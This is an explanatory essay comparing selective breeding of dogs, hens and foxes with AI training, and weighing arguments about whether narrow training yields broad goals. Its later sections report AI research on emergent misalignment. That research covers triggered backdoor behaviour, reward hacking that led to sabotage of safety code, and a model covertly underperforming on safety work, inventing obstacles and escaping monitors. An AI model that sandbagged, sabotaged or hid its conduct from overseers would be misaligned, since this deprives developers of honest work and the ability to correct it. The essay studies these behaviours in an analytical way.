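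Christiano describes the conclusion as tentative, and he states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them. In the same post, he accepts that a sufficiently capable system could do well in training with almost any motivation, because doing well would preserve its influence. His breeders could fail in the same way, because a clever human who wanted descendants could act friendly to get them.

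Others have made the comparison with dogs. Breeders kept the dogs that behaved well around people, not the ones best at spreading their genes in every possible environment, so it makes more sense to ask whether dogs do what their breeders wanted than whether they care about fitness. By that standard, the results are fairly good. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But a dog with superhuman intelligence might be dangerous, because it might prefer to replace its owner with something that threw sticks all day.

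Breeding also resembles AI training in a way that childhood learning does not, because breeders and AI developers can choose what to reward. A child's reward circuits come from its genes, and they sometimes reward bullying or cheating even if the parents disapprove.

This gives reason to expect that people can get a disposition they select for, but not much reason to expect that the animal will want little else. A sheepdog's breeders may have cared only about herding, but the dog also wants food, company and a warm place to sleep, because its ancestors already had those desires and herding didn't require removing them.

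### What developers can do that evolution could not

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's chapter on evolution for similar reasons. He wrote that developers will be trying to produce AI systems that behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that maximise fitness in them. Developers can watch a system in many different situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape an individual mind throughout training instead of picking among random variants, and they can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train against a general desire for power or self-replication, which evolution selected for.

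Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the chapter more completely in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They do not use the breeding comparison, but like Pope they stress that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent changes every parameter. Their example of predictable training is a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to agree. They also point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them in later versions.

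Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems have "alien drives", citing chatbots that cheated on coding tasks, flattered their users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, and that it is rare. Their reply seems right about most of the examples, but it doesn't support the case for narrow goals, since humans have many drives.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger, who defends the book, agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He says the book uses evolution to illustrate that the link between a training target and a mind's eventual goals is complicated by default. He also makes the argument without evolution. He argues that selecting hard for success tends to produce minds with "many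 complex internal forces" whose balance produces success in training, and that today's systems show signs of such forces. He thinks developers' fixes mostly hide the problem. For example, a model may follow its rules until the user switches to Portuguese.

Bensinger's first step is close to the strong conclusion, that a narrow objective tends to produce broad goals. His evidence comes from language models, which learned from the writing of people with many conflicting drives. Conflicting drives in such a model could come from either the training process or the text, and his examples don't show which.

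MacAskill answered that none of this justifies near-certainty of disaster. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 1 to 10%, depending on the definition, and said he favours working on many partial remedies at once. Other defenders of the book reply that the most important test is impossible. Developers can put a system in thousands of situations, but they can't give it a real opportunity to seize power and see what it does, and a clever system may not believe that a staged opportunity is real. Dog breeding has no equivalent problem, because dogs have never had an opportunity to take control from their breeders.

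### Starting from a known animal

Another reply is that dog breeders start with an animal whose traits are already familiar and whose offspring vary in fairly predictable ways, and a few generations of selection can change it only so far. Even with these advantages and a clear target, breeders produced pugs that struggle to breathe. A network trained from random numbers has no familiar starting point, so the result could be strange in ways that nobody thought to check. Defenders of this view point to tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can barely tell orange from green. Tigers evolved to be hidden from deer, and how they looked to animals with better colour vision made no difference. Developers may likewise leave a system with striking traits that none of their tests can detect.

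The opposing side answers that gradient descent has advantages that outweigh this. Developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs and so train a model to write good English, while no amount of breeding could teach a dog to do the same. The opposing side also objects to the idea that training picks at random from all the systems that would pass the tests. Networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit the data, so a very odd and complicated set of goals is less likely than a simple one. The other side replies that nobody knows which simple pattern a network will learn from a given set of data, and that it may not be the one the developers intended.

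Modern language models only partly fit either side's description. Like breeding, the later stages of their training start with something that already has many abilities and tendencies, so breeding may be a better guide to those stages than to training as a whole.

### Hens selected for eggs

Laying hens are a good test because breeders selected them for the number of eggs they laid, which seems as narrow a measure as any. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982. Muir housed hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. A hen that laid well by driving others from the food would therefore gain nothing if her sisters died.

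Between the second and sixth generations, the yearly death rate in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens in individual cages (9.1%), where no other hen could peck them. The number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. More than half of that gain came from hens living longer. In Muir's figures, average survival rose from 169 days to 348, while the daily rate of laying rose from 52% to 68%. At the old rate of laying, hens that survived 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs.

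The 1996 experiment did not itself include a line selected on individual performance. For that, researchers compared Muir's hens with a commercial line from the same original stock, which the breeding company had continued to select for about 20 years by the productivity of hens in single-bird cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, give the death rates when all the birds lived twelve to a cage with untrimmed beaks:

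| Line of hens | How breeders selected it | Deaths by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productivity in single-bird cages | 89% |
| Unselected control | Random breeding from the original stock | 54% |
| Group-selected | Performance of families in shared cages | 20% |

In single-bird cages, the commercial hens were the best layers of the three, but in the shared cages the group-selected hens laid better than both others. A breeder who tested the commercial hens only in the conditions used for selection would have seen steady improvement and no sign of the pecking.

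*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* gives the usual explanation, which is that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, so breeding from them spreads aggression. That can't fully explain the result here, because a hen alone in a cage cannot raise her score by hurting others. Some of the same genes may increase both laying and aggression, or aggression may have changed for other reasons when nothing selected against it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that deaths linked to aggression rose about tenfold over more than 20 years of selection in a commercial line, a far larger ratio than the one between 54% and 89%.

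An experiment with Japanese quail avoids some of these doubts. Researchers selected two sets of birds for their weight at 43 days, using the same method and the same kind of 16-bird cage. The only difference was whether cage-mates were half-siblings or a random mixture. According to Muir and colleagues, the response to selection was about ten times larger among the birds housed with relatives, and was not clearly different from zero among the others. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% among the birds housed with relatives and 8.5% among the others. Changing the cage-mates while keeping the same selection criterion therefore affected both weight and mortality, even though mortality was not part of the criterion.

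The direction of such side effects is hard to predict. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that hens with high feed efficiency were less aggressive than inefficient ones, but that selection for more eggs made hens more aggressive and selection for lean meat made some pigs more fearful.

These results partly support Christiano, since Muir got peaceful hens within a few generations once his procedure made peacefulness count. They also partly support the pessimists, because the commercial breeders were competent people selecting for something they wanted too. But neither line acquired a new kind of goal, since selection only strengthened or weakened the aggression chickens already had. Decades of selection for eggs also didn't produce hens that care only about laying. Hens still have inherited behaviours such as dust-bathing, roosting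 and nesting, which is why Muir and colleagues list the lack of space for them in conventional cages as a welfare problem.

### Foxes selected for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk to breed tame foxes. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment began with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm. The researchers tested how each young fox reacted to people, and typically let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They limited the foxes' contact with humans so that any tameness would come from genes rather than training.

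The researchers called the tamest foxes the "elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the researchers like dogs. In the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were elite, and in the twentieth, 35%. By 1999, after more than 30 generations, 70 to 80% were. This is very clear evidence that breeders can get a disposition by selecting for it.

The experiment became famous for its apparent side effects. Some of the tame foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails, although the researchers said they had selected only for behaviour. Many people have cited this as proof that selection for one trait brings a whole package of others. Trut's own figures are more modest:

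| Trait | Tame foxes | Ordinary farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patch on the head | 12.4% | 0.71% |
| Curly tail | 9.4% | 0.83% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |
| Short tail | 0.14% | 0.002% |

Curly tails were about eleven times as common in the tame foxes, but most tame foxes did not have one. Floppy ears were hardly more common than before and occurred in fewer than one fox in 400.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) challenged the story further in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show tame foxes with white patches on those farms. Some of the supposed side effects therefore existed before the experiment, and they could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population. In a reply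 that year, Trut and two colleagues disputed the comparison between the Canadian foxes and Belyaev's.

Lord and colleagues' criticism does not cast doubt on the change in behaviour, so the fox experiment is still good evidence that breeders can select for friendliness. It is poor evidence that this selection produces a range of unintended effects, and weaker evidence that it produces unintended goals, because even a real link between tameness and curly tails would involve the animal's body, not its goals.

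### Language models trained on insecure code

AI research has a much better example of a narrow change with wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers removed examples in which comments or variable names revealed the flaw. Nothing in the data concerned politics, personal advice or the future of humanity.

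They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On the eight questions chosen for the main test, it gave answers they called *misaligned* about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100, and only coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

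When Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code as a control, the effect did not appear, so further training on programming was not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the assistant's insecure code stayed the same but the user said it was for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on whether the code betrayed the person asking for it, and the model had not simply learned to associate writing flawed code with being evil. A third comparison model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code, which still refused most such requests.

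In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a marker. The model then gave misaligned answers to about half of the main questions when they contained the marker, and to fewer than one in a thousand when they didn't. A developer who didn't know about the marker could have tested this model at length and found nothing wrong, much as the pecking would not have shown up in tests in single-bird cages.

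More varied data also led to more misalignment. Models trained once on 6,000 examples became more misaligned than models trained repeatedly on 500, although the amount of training was the same. This fits Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that wider training favours goals with fewer restrictions, but all the examples here involved programming.

### Why the general change is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned more broadly. This is surprising because we might expect gradient descent to make the smallest change that fits the data, and "write insecure code" sounds like a smaller change than "be malicious". They had already found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to try dangerous sports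 had the same effect. The models trained on these gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and nearly all of their answers were coherent.

To find out whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else, they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Training then minimised

*L* + λ*D*,

where *L* is the error on the bad medical advice, *D* measures how far the model's answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

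The researchers found that the general solution was more efficient, meaning that a parameter change of a given size reduced *L* more. It was also more stable, since small random disturbances to the parameters harmed its performance less. The direction of the general change also influenced the model's predictions for ordinary text more, which suggests that the model already used that direction to represent something. A model that can already represent malicious advice needs only to produce more of it. To be malicious only about medicine, it must also learn to limit the malice to that subject.

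Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger when a model turned misaligned. The most important one was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its original training text. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

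This evidence complicates the idea that a preference for simple patterns will keep a network's goals narrow, because in these models the simpler pattern was the broader one. It also suggests that broad effects don't require many motives. The model may have acquired a single disposition, roughly "act like a bad character", that applied to nearly every subject. That is very different from the many separate wants that humans have.

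The way developers describe a task can also affect how broadly a model applies what it learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model with rewards on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the model learned something different from the same actions once they no longer implied bad intentions.

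All of these models had learned from a vast amount of human writing before the narrow training began, so the insecure code brought out representations of villains, lies and takeovers that they already had. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had no chatbot training, which suggests that the original text was important. A network trained from scratch on nothing but insecure code would have no representation of Nazis or sleeping pills, so it could not generalise to them. The experiment therefore shows that adding narrow training to a broad model can change the model broadly, but not what narrow training does by itself. Most developers also add narrow training to a broad model.

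### A disposition that OpenAI did not choose

Betley and colleagues chose harmful data on purpose, but OpenAI had not set out to create the disposition it describes in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, covertly did worse work on some safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles.

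OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but the model hid its reluctance, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

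The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The doubts may have come from human writing, where objections to helping someone deceive an overseer are common. But that wouldn't explain why the earlier model showed no gap, or why the gap grew when rewards were shaping the behaviour. It is also unclear whether the model had a lasting motive or only a habit that certain descriptions triggered.

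OpenAI chose the data and the rewards and still got a disposition it had not intended, which counts against the view that a designer's control is enough to determine what dispositions a model develops. The case also illustrates the advantage that MacAskill described, because once staff had noticed the problem, OpenAI could measure it by changing the description while keeping the work the same.
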